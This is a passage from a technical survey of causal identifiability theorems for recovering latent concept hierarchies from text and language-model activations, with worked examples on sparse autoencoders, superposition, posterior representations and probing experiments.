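Suppose $x = 3d + c$, where $d$ is 0 or 1 and $c$ lies between 0 and 1. Then $x$ lies between 0 and 1 when $d = 0$ and between 3 and 4 when $d = 1$, so the interval containing $x$ determines $d$. In general, each joint state produces a connected piece of the observation space, and the pieces cannot overlap because $g$ is invertible.

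However, the conditions do not quite guarantee a gap. Let $c$ be any non-negative number, with $x = -c$ when $d = 0$ and $x = 1/(1+c)$ when $d = 1$. The piece for $d = 0$ contains every number up to and including 0, and the piece for $d = 1$ contains every number above 0 up to and including 1. The pieces do not overlap, but nothing in the data marks the boundary between them. Requiring $c$ to be bounded as well guarantees a gap.

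### Separating the concepts

The first stage then splits the joint state into separate concepts, using a result from Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2021), in *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles*. This step needs $x$ to have several parts $x_1, x_2, \dots$, such as regions of an image. For any set $S$ of parts, let $k(S)$ be the number of distinct distributions that the joint states produce on $S$. Then

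$$k(S) = \prod_{d_i \in \mathrm{Pa}(S)} (\text{number of values of } d_i)$$

Suppose all concepts are binary, $x_1$ has the parent $d_1$, and $x_3$ has the parents $d_1$ and $d_2$. The counts are 2 for $x_1$, 4 for $x_3$ and 4 for the two together. The base-2 logarithms of these counts are the numbers of parents, 1, 2 and 2, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ share $1 + 2 - 2 = 1$ parent. Enough such counts determine which concepts affect which parts.

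This step has three further conditions:

- Every joint state of the latent variables, including the higher-level ones, has positive probability, and any two states of a variable's parents give that variable different distributions.
- The no-twins and maximality conditions described earlier for text hold.
- No concept's set of affected parts lies inside another concept's set.

### Finding the hierarchy

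The second stage replaces the covariance matrix with a table of joint probabilities, since covariances between categories depend on how one numbers them. The table $P_{A,B}$ has a row for each joint state of the variables in $A$ and a column for each joint state of those in $B$. If a binary variable $L$ is the only common cause of four binary indicators, the table of two indicators against the other two is a sum of two rank-1 tables, one for each value of $L$, so it has rank 2.

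The theorem uses the non-negative rank, the smallest $r$ for which the table is a product of two matrices with no negative entries and inner dimension $r$:

$$\mathrm{rank}_+(P_{A,B}) = \min\{\text{number of joint states of } \mathbf{L} : \mathbf{L} \text{ separates } A \text{ from } B\}$$

Separation here means blocking treks, as in the 2023 theorem of Dong and colleagues, and the rank now counts states instead of variables.

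Kong, Chen and colleagues assume only that every conditional independence is due to the graph, but the theorem requires an assumption closer to rank faithfulness. Suppose a latent variable has three states and two indicators, each with three values. In the three states, one indicator has the distributions $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, $(0.45, 0.1, 0.45)$ and $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$. The middle distribution is the average of the other two, so the joint probability table of the two indicators has non-negative rank 2 instead of the 3 the theorem predicts, even though no unexpected independence appears.

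The graph must also meet three conditions:

- Each latent variable corresponds to its own atomic cover, now measured in states. A latent variable with $k$ states needs pure children with at least $k+1$ joint states, and other neighbours with at least $k+1$. Two binary pure children and two more binary neighbours are enough for a binary latent variable.
- No latent variable belongs to a triangle of three mutually connected variables.
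- Suppose two covers $L_1$ and $L_2$ are both causes of every variable in a set $C$, and $A$ is the smallest set that separates the covers. If any of these sets contains a latent variable, $C$ and $A$ must together have at least as many states as $L_1$ and $L_2$ together.

The algorithm uses the search of Dong and colleagues. It treats each latent state as a separate node until the end, then merges the nodes of each cover into one variable. It recovers the graph up to Markov equivalence and the merging of some redundant latent variables.

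### Results on simulated data and images

Kong, Chen and colleagues ran both stages on nine simulated graphs with binary latent variables and reached average F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.98. Kivva and colleagues' method, which has no higher-level latent variables, scored 0.63 to 0.69. Kong, Chen and colleagues also tested the second stage on seven other graphs, using the true values of $d$. It scored 0.95 or above on four graphs and 0.73 to 0.75 on the other three, two of which did not meet its conditions. Dong and colleagues' linear method scored between 0 and 0.63.

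The simulated observations came from a mixture of Gaussians, with one Gaussian per joint state and truncated tails to reduce overlap, so the first stage had well-separated clusters to find. The second stage used ordinary rank, which takes much less computation than non-negative rank.

The paper also tested concept levels in Stable Diffusion by adding words to the prompt at different points in a 50-step generation. Adding "dog" worked only at the start, while "wide eyes" still worked at step 5. Changing the dog altered the eyes but not a tree's branches. These results fit a hierarchy, but the concepts came from prompts, so the experiment did not test whether either stage can recover concepts from activations.

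### Recovering features from a superposed vector

When a vector $x = \sum_j f_j w_j$ has more feature directions $w_j$ than coordinates, and the features $f_j$ are continuous and can take any values, $x$ does not determine them, as in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. The first stage is therefore impossible for a model that puts all the features in $c$.

Sparsity can restore uniqueness. Suppose at most $k$ features are active at once. If two allowed sets of values give the same vector, their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries and gives the zero vector. The vector therefore determines the features if

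$$\text{every set of at most } 2k \text{ directions is linearly independent.}$$

This requires at least $2k$ coordinates (if there are at least $2k$ features), but it does not require as many coordinates as features.

Consider three binary features in two dimensions, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$:

| Active features | Vector |
|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) |
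| 3 | (1, 1) |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) |
| 1 and 3 | (2, 1) |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 2) |

With at most one active feature, the four possible vectors are all different. With two allowed, features 1 and 2 together give the same vector as feature 3 alone. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that no decoder, however complex, can distinguish patterns of active features that produce the same vector.

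Discreteness can help even without sparsity. If the third direction is $(2,2)$, all eight combinations of the binary features give different vectors. If the features were continuous, different combinations could still give the same vector, since features 1 and 2 at strength 2 match feature 3 at strength 1. But the gaps between vectors shrink quickly as binary features are added. Twenty binary features have more than a million combinations. If their directions lie in a plane and have length at most 1, the vectors fit in an area of 400, so at least two are within about 0.02 of each other. Any continuous variation larger than that could hide the difference between them.

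Even when the solution is unique, a simple decoder may not find it. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of coordinates needed to read every combination of $k$ active features with one linear map grows nearly as $k^2$. Searching for a sparse solution can succeed with a number of coordinates proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, where $n$ is the number of features, if the directions are suitable.

One standard guarantee covers

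$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two directions. For 6,144 features in the 768 coordinates of Pythia-160m, $\mu$ is at least 0.034, so this guarantee covers at most 15 active features. SAEs often keep 32 or 64. A condition called restricted isometry, which requires small sets of directions to be nearly orthogonal, can guarantee recovery for larger $k$. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as poorly understood whether SAEs learn directions that meet such conditions. The paper also argues that the usual SAE encoder is too simple to solve the sparse recovery problem in general, even when the directions are known.

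### Whether a residual vector fits the first stage

These results make it plausible that a residual vector determines its sparse features, but the first stage requires more than that.

When the whole activation vector is the single observation, gaps must separate the vectors that belong to different discrete states. Suppose each of the three features in the example is either absent or present with a continuous strength, and only one can be present at a time. If the strength is always at least 0.5, the vectors form the origin and three separate rays. If it can be arbitrarily small, the rays meet at the origin and the data form a single piece, so the first stage finds one state instead of four. The example also violates the theorem's requirement that every continuous variable be recoverable in every state, because the strength of an absent feature does not affect the vector. The argument from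 separate pieces needs the gaps but does not depend on this requirement.

Sparsity also conflicts with the condition that every joint state has positive probability. If no two of the three binary features are ever active together, only four of their eight joint states exist. The vectors are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so each coordinate has two values and the pair has four. Counting components then gives two binary concepts, one per coordinate, and feature 3 appears to be both of them at once. If joint activity is rare instead of impossible, the condition holds but has little practical use, because thirty binary features have more than a billion joint states, most of which would not appear in a million samples.

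The third condition of the separation step also requires different concepts to affect different parts of the vector. Dense feature directions have nonzero entries in every coordinate, so all concepts affect the same parts and the condition fails. Even with a map from the whole vector to the joint state of the concepts, the researcher still could not separate them in this way.

### How errors enter the hierarchy

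A researcher could replace the first stage with an SAE and record each latent as present or absent. The second stage would then treat the SAE's errors, such as absorption, as facts about the concepts.

Some labeling errors do little harm. If each binary label is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of everything else, the covariance between any two labels falls to 64 percent of its true value, but the rank of the table stays the same. The test can still detect the same structure, but it needs more samples.

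Errors that depend on other concepts are worse. Suppose a decoder for the earlier directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ always chooses the explanation with fewer active features. Let $L$ be present in half the samples. When $L$ is present, features 1 and 2 each occur independently with probability 0.6, and when it is absent, neither occurs. Feature 3 never occurs.

Features 1 and 2 occur together in 18 percent of samples, and in all of these the decoder reports feature 3 instead. The second stage therefore receives a false indicator that fires only when $L$ is present. It also receives indicators for features 1 and 2 that are each active in 12 percent of samples rather than 30. The covariance between these two indicators should be $0.18 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, but it is $-0.12 \times 0.12 = -0.0144$ because the decoder never reports them together.

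A false indicator can also suggest an extra latent variable. Suppose $L$ causes four binary concepts, but the first stage marks concept 1 as present whenever concept 1 or concept 3 is present. Two of the three splits then generally have rank 4 instead of 2, for the same reason that a feature shared by two coordinates raised the rank from 1 to 2.

If the first stage misses a concept altogether, the second may have fewer than the four indicators that a rank test needs.

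### Differences between paired activations

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, take the difference between the activation vectors of two texts as the observation. They assume that features combine linearly, so that

$$\tilde x - x = \sum_{j \in V} (\tilde f_j - f_j)\, w_j$$

where $V$ is the set of features that differ in at least one pair. Features outside $V$ cancel. In the two-dimensional example, if feature 3 never differs within a pair, each difference has a unique explanation in terms of features 1 and 2, even though the vectors themselves do not.

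A Sparse Shift Autoencoder (SSAE) has a linear encoder and decoder, up to constant terms, with one unit for each feature in $V$. It minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero units to the true average number of changed features. Joshi and colleagues prove that it recovers the changes in each feature, up to order and scale, under the following conditions:

- The directions of the features in $V$ are linearly independent, so $V$ has at most as many features as the vector has coordinates.
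- The changes span all $|V|$ dimensions.
- For every feature in $V$, the pairs in which it stays fixed between them include changes in all the others.
- Given which features change, the sizes of their changes have a continuous joint density.

Without the sparsity limit, the method recovers the changes only up to an invertible linear mixture. To see how sparsity removes the mixture, suppose half the pairs change only feature 1 and half change only feature 2. The true representation has one nonzero value per pair. If one unit contained the sum of the two changes and the other contained feature 2's change, the average would rise to 1.5 nonzero values per pair.

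The directions need not be nearly orthogonal, which matters if related concepts have similar directions. But the density condition excludes binary concepts. Suppose a third of pairs change only language, a third change only gender, and a third change both, always between masculine French and feminine English. Separate units for language and gender have an average of $4/3$ nonzero values per pair. One unit for the joint change and one for language alone have the same average, so sparsity does not distinguish the two solutions. One of the datasets has these proportions, and the printed examples that change both concepts are all between masculine French and feminine English. Variation between words may still distinguish the solutions in real activations.

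Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer vectors from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. They matched learned units to known concepts and averaged the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The table compares the SSAE with a public SAE for each model.

| Changes in the data | Gemma: SSAE | Gemma: SAE | Pythia: SSAE | Pythia: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
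| Language and gender | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| English to French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The large advantage with two target languages appears only in Gemma. In Gemma, linear probes trained with concept labels scored 1.00 on sycophancy and 0.90 on refusal, so these concepts were easier to read from the vectors than the SSAE's scores suggest. A direction learned from occupation words moved the vectors of household words from English towards French more accurately than the SAE directions did.

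On synthetic data with 3, 4 and 10 continuous concepts, which met the density condition, the SSAE scored at least 0.99, while the same model without the sparsity limit scored 0.77 to 0.87. On five language datasets, the SSAE scored 0.93 to 0.99 when the number of units matched the number of changing concepts, but 0.69 to 0.76 when it had more units. Steering accuracy improved with the extra units, so a direction can be useful for steering even when the units do not match single concepts.

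An SSAE finds features, not the causes above them, but its outputs could serve as indicators for a linear theorem. The result of a rank test then depends on how the pairs of texts are chosen. If each pair changes only one feature and the changes average zero, changes in different features have zero covariance, so the test finds no common cause. If the two texts are independent draws from the same dataset, the covariance matrix of the changes is twice that of the features. In the base example, the changes in the indicators then have variance 4 and covariance 2, and all three splits still pass.

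Joshi and colleagues suggest sampling pairs at random in practice. In a broad dataset, almost every feature would differ in some pair, and $V$ would again exceed the number of coordinates. A dataset with a narrow range of topics might keep $V$ small enough while preserving the covariances, but to choose the number of units, the researcher would need to know roughly how many features vary in the dataset.

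## The text as the observed data and activations as inferences from it

A researcher can apply a latent hierarchy theorem to the text that the network reads, rather than to its neurons, SAE latents or activation vectors. The tokens are then the observed variables, and the latent variables are the concepts behind the text, such as its topic or the writer's mood. The residual stream holds what the network has inferred about these concepts from the tokens, and is not part of the causal model.

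### Where the noise in activations comes from

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that the vector at each position in a transformer depends only on the tokens up to that position. The same text always produces the same activations, apart from rounding errors, so the only randomness in a set of recorded activations comes from the choice of texts.

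Many of the theorems require every indicator to have noise of its own. Activations can meet this requirement only if they draw on different words, because the noise of a shared word enters both activations, just as the noise of a shared feature enters two coordinates.

This overlap is normal in a transformer, because activations at later positions can depend on every token that activations at earlier positions can. Running the network separately on different passages keeps the noise separate if the passages are independent given the concepts. The passages are then the real indicators, and the network only condenses each one into a few numbers.

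### How a posterior differs from a measurement

A network that predicts text well has reason to combine evidence from many words. The ideal result is a posterior, the probability of a concept given the tokens so far. Suppose a concept $L$ is present in half of all texts, and each of two tokens indicates correctly whether it is present with probability 0.8, independently given $L$. Each token is a noisy measurement of $L$. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of $L$ by 4 for every token in favour and divides them by 4 for every token against:

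| Tokens | Posterior after the first | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|
| Both in favour | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| First in favour, second against | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| First against, second in favour | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Both against | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The second token has its own chance of being wrong, but the second posterior builds on the first, so a misleading first token distorts both posteriors. In log-odds, the second posterior is the first plus or minus $\log 4$, so the two form a chain like the readouts at successive layers.

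A posterior also depends on how common the concept is. If $L$ were present in only 10 percent of texts, two tokens in favour would give a posterior of 0.64 instead of 0.94, even though the tokens would be just as reliable.

Related concepts cause a further problem, because the posterior for one depends on evidence about the other. Suppose $L_1$ and $L_2$ are each present in half of all texts and agree in 90 percent of them, and each has one token that correctly indicates its presence or absence with probability 0.8. Each token is a pure child of its concept. But when the first token indicates that $L_1$ is present, the posterior probability of $L_1$ is 0.92 if the second token indicates that $L_2$ is present and 0.58 if it indicates that $L_2$ is absent. T-MEX, the test for whether a learned variable has one cause, would therefore detect a second cause. A network that ignored the second token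 would have a purer indicator of $L_1$ but make worse predictions.

### Next-token prediction and log posteriors

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive what a language model's final vector should contain if concepts generate the text. In their model, discrete concepts $c$ produce both the context $x$ and the next token $y$:

$$p(x, y) = \sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(y \mid c)\,p(c)$$

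The concepts may cause one another in any acyclic pattern, and they need no pure children.

The network computes the probability of each next token from $f(x) \cdot g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the final vector and $g(y)$ contains the output weights for token $y$. Comparing two tokens removes the normalising constant:

$$f(x) \cdot \big(g(y_j) - g(y_0)\big) = \log \frac{p(y_j \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)}$$

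Bayes' rule turns the right-hand side into a weighted sum of log posteriors, a constant and a remainder. With enough tokens to compare, one can solve for $f(x)$. If the remainder is small, the result is

$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)]_i + b$$

where $c_i$ runs through every joint combination of concept values.

The theorem assumes that the network predicts the next token perfectly. It also has four further conditions:

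- There are enough next tokens with different output weights to span all the coordinates of the vector.
- The context and next token together almost determine the concepts.
- The tokens in the comparison barely change the probabilities of the concepts, and the permitted change shrinks as the concepts become more certain.
- Given the context, adding one of these tokens instead of another barely changes the log posterior of any combination.

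The approximation is weaker than it looks. In the example with one concept, let the next token also match $L$ with probability 0.8. Before any evidence, the log-odds of $L$ and of the next token are both 0, so a linear relation would make them proportional:

| Context tokens, all in favour | Log-odds of $L$ | Log-odds of the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 5.55 | 1.37 |

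The next token's log-odds level off because even a reader who is certain of $L$ can predict the token only 80 percent of the time. The third condition excludes this example, but the problem remains when the next token is less informative. If the token matches $L$ with probability 0.51, its log-odds are 0.024, 0.035 and 0.040. Both sides of the approximation are then nearly constant, so their difference is small, but the next token's log-odds follow the posterior rather than its logarithm. The logarithmic relation is exact in the opposite case, when the next token reveals $L$ with certainty.

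The theorem also does not recover the concepts. Twenty binary concepts have more than a million combinations, while the final vector has far fewer coordinates, so $A$ has no inverse.

In simulations with random causal graphs, Liu, Gong and colleagues found that linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew. For real models, they used pairs of texts that differ in one of 27 binary concepts to compute a difference vector and train a linear classifier for each concept. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models, each classifier responded strongly to its own concept's difference vector and weakly to the others, as the theory predicts. However, the classifiers and difference vectors came from the same pairs, which makes a match more likely. The test supports separate linear directions for these concepts, but it would give much the same result if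 activations held noisy measurements instead of log posteriors.

### Concept Component Analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, replace the joint combinations with separate concepts:

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell \mid x)\big] + b$$

Twenty binary concepts need 40 entries instead of about a million. The conditions resemble those of the 2025 theorem, except that the context alone must almost determine the concepts.

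This replacement is exact if the concepts are independent given the context, but a hierarchy often makes them dependent. Suppose that, given the context, there is a 99 percent chance that two concepts are both present and a 1 percent chance that both are absent. Multiplying their individual probabilities gives "both absent" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, which doubles the size of its logarithm.

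The method, ConCA, trains an autoencoder to undo the mixture. Unlike an ordinary SAE, it has no ReLU in its encoder, which is linear apart from a normalisation step, and it applies the sparsity penalty after an approximately exponential transformation. It does this because its units estimate log probabilities, and a log probability of 0 means that the concept is certainly present, whereas a value of 0 in an SAE means that the latent is inactive.

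Liu, Gao and colleagues compared ConCA's units with the estimates of linear classifiers trained on the same 27 concepts. Across Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, the best version of ConCA reached average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, while SAEs reached 0.60 to 0.70. The classifiers are linear, which may favour ConCA's nearly linear encoder. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, ConCA often did better than SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also did better on nearly all of the eight datasets that differed from the training data.

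ConCA's units would have two weaknesses as indicators in a rank test. If the encoder were exactly linear, the rank of their covariance matrix could not exceed the number of coordinates in the activation, a limit that an SAE's ReLU removes. And if the units do estimate posteriors, they are all computed from the same context, so their errors are not independent.

### Reasoning traces as observed variables

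In the theorem from *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, June 2026), the observed variables are the tokens of a model's written reasoning and a description of the problem. Activations are not included. The latent variables are discrete choices at several levels. Some are choices of skill, such as substitution, and others are choices of which earlier result to use next.

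As in the text theorem of Kong, Xie and colleagues, the arrows run from tokens up to concepts. Each latent variable is a deterministic function of its parents, so a complete trace fixes all the latent variables, and the theorem does not require a noisy measurement of each choice. It still requires rank faithfulness, but now for the non-negative ranks of conditional probability tables. Each latent variable also needs a local cue, which is a parent that affects no other latent variable and has more possible values than the latent variable itself.

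For example, someone solving $2(x+3) = 14$ can divide first or expand first. The next line might be "$x+3 = 7$", "divide both sides by 2" or "$2x+6 = 14$". The first two lines result from the same choice, so the rest of the trace has the same distribution after either. A table with a row for each line and a column for each continuation therefore has two proportional rows and a non-negative rank of 2 instead of 3, which reveals a latent variable with two values. The remaining conditions ensure, among other things, that different choices have different observable consequences and that no two latent variables have identical neighbours.

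Kong, Liu and colleagues use the theorem to explain why reinforcement learning helps after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. If every solution to a type of problem follows the same template, each skill always appears in the same surroundings, and it is impossible to tell from the text where one skill ends and another begins. Reinforcement learning produces more varied traces and rewards those with correct answers.

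The experiments tested this on string transformations with 24 skills and 10 ways of passing results between steps. A model fine-tuned on three-step problems solved 4.8 percent of new four-step problems. Further reinforcement learning raised this to 14.8 percent when it used single operations and 42.6 percent when it used three-step problems. These results are consistent with reusable skills, but three-step problems are also more similar to the test problems than single operations are. The experiments did not apply the identification procedure to the traces, so they do not show that it can recover a hierarchy from them.

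### Experiments with known hidden structure

Researchers can check what activations contain by generating the training text themselves. In a hidden Markov process, a hidden state changes at random from token to token and affects which tokens appear. Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to predict the exact posterior over hidden states from the activations (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). For a process with three states, predictions from the final layer closely matched the posteriors, including their fractal arrangement.

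A second process had 36 distinct posteriors, many of which gave the same next-token prediction. Shai, Marzen and colleagues could recover these posteriors only by combining the vectors from all layers. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true posteriors ($R^2$ = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31). The network had kept information about the hidden state beyond what was needed to predict the next token, but no single layer's vector contained all of it.

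Balcells, Lee and colleagues extended this to six open language models that had not trained on the processes. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov processes. Linear probes recovered the posterior with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. For most types of process, probes also did surprisingly well on sequences without long-range structure, so part of this score reflects recent letters alone. For processes whose posterior contains more information than the next-token probabilities, activations usually predicted the posterior better than those probabilities or their logarithms did.

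The logarithms of the next-token probabilities could also be read from the activations. When Balcells, Lee and colleagues changed the posterior at one layer, these logarithms usually changed to match in later layers, though less clearly in the Gemma models. This suggests that the network infers the posterior first, then uses it to compute the prediction. It also fits the worked example above, in which the final vector has to match the next token's log-odds rather than the concept's. But posteriors need not have a simple linear form. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a model's beliefs about a mean and standard deviation lie on curved surfaces in activation space.

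*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used more realistic text. Jerpelea steered Gemma 2 2B at every token along one of eight unrelated SAE directions while it wrote 400,000 short documents. The active direction usually stayed the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new 110-million-parameter model trained on these documents encoded the posterior over the eight directions with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A probe on its activations identified the active direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made. The hidden variable was thus harder to track in ordinary language, but it could still be partly recovered.

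Generated grammars come closer to a latent hierarchy. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a five-layer transformer on sentences from a tree with five levels of hidden symbols, in which each symbol produces two symbols below it. No two hidden symbols can produce the same pair, so the complete sentence determines the whole tree, as *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains.

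In layer 1, every second position encoded the parent of the latest pair of tokens. In layer 2, every fourth position encoded the grandparent of the latest four tokens. The layers matched the levels less cleanly from layer 3, which already contained some information about the next level up. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) found that in transformers trained on more flexible grammars, the final layer linearly encoded the hidden symbols at every level. A single layer can therefore contain several levels of a hierarchy, and the level a vector encodes can depend on its position. Pooling tokens from all positions would then mix different variables in one column of the data, which violates the requirement that samples be comparable.

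All these experiments rely on probes, and a probe may compute a hidden variable from the words instead of finding it in the network. Jin and Rinard (2024) control for this in *Latent Causal Probing*. They trained a model on programs that move a robot around a grid, showing it only the starting grid, the final grid and the instructions. They then trained probes to predict the robot's state after each instruction. As a baseline, they trained the same probes to predict states under altered rules, in which, for example, "turn right" turned the robot left. A probe that computed the states entirely by itself should learn either set of rules equally well.

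For program lengths that had appeared in training, nonlinear probes were right about 48 to 51 percent of the time, 12 to 15 percentage points above the baseline. For other lengths, they were right 52 to 58 percent of the time, but only 4 to 7 points above the baseline. The model had learned something about the hidden states, but raw accuracy greatly overstated how much and was misleadingly higher for the lengths that had not appeared in training.

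### Whether the network uses the hierarchy in the text

Even if a theorem recovers the hierarchy behind a body of text, the network may use a different one, because several causal models can explain the same text. Jin and Rinard give the example of an instruction that sends a robot to a random place and another that brings it back. The starting and final grids are the same as under the true rules, but the state in between is different. A theorem's conditions rule out many such alternatives, but the network does not have to satisfy those conditions.

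Training also seems to favor some structures over others. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) combined five hidden processes so that each token reflected all five at once. Tracking the processes jointly takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each one separately takes only 10 in total. When the processes were independent, the network's activations settled into about 10 dimensions. When the processes depended on each other in ways that separate tracking could not capture, the network still learned the separate version first and only gradually used more dimensions. A network may therefore represent concepts as unrelated even though they are related in the text, at least for part of its training.

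Accurate prediction constrains what information the network holds about the text, but does not determine how the network organises it. If two contexts lead to different predictions, the network has to distinguish them, so it must hold whatever part of the posterior affects its predictions. But a common cause and a selection effect can produce exactly the same distribution of text, and a network could predict that text perfectly without representing either one.

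Jerpelea's experiment provides more direct evidence that the organisation can follow the text. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight directions, using only tokens from before the first switch so that traces of a neighbouring direction could not create a ring. The averages still formed a ring in part of the activation space, and of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best. That order had no such advantage in a second model, which was trained on text where the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. The evidence is correlational, because Jerpelea did not test whether altering the ring changes the model's predictions.

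Interventions can test whether the network uses a structure. Balcells, Lee and colleagues replaced the posterior at the last ten positions with one from a different sequence, and the model's predictions shifted towards those implied by the new posterior. Random posteriors did not have this effect. The effect may have come only from the part of the posterior that determines the next token, and the experiment involved hidden states at a single level. To test a hierarchy, a researcher could change the network's estimate of a broad concept and check whether its estimates of the narrower concepts below it change in later layers while its estimates of unrelated concepts stay the same.
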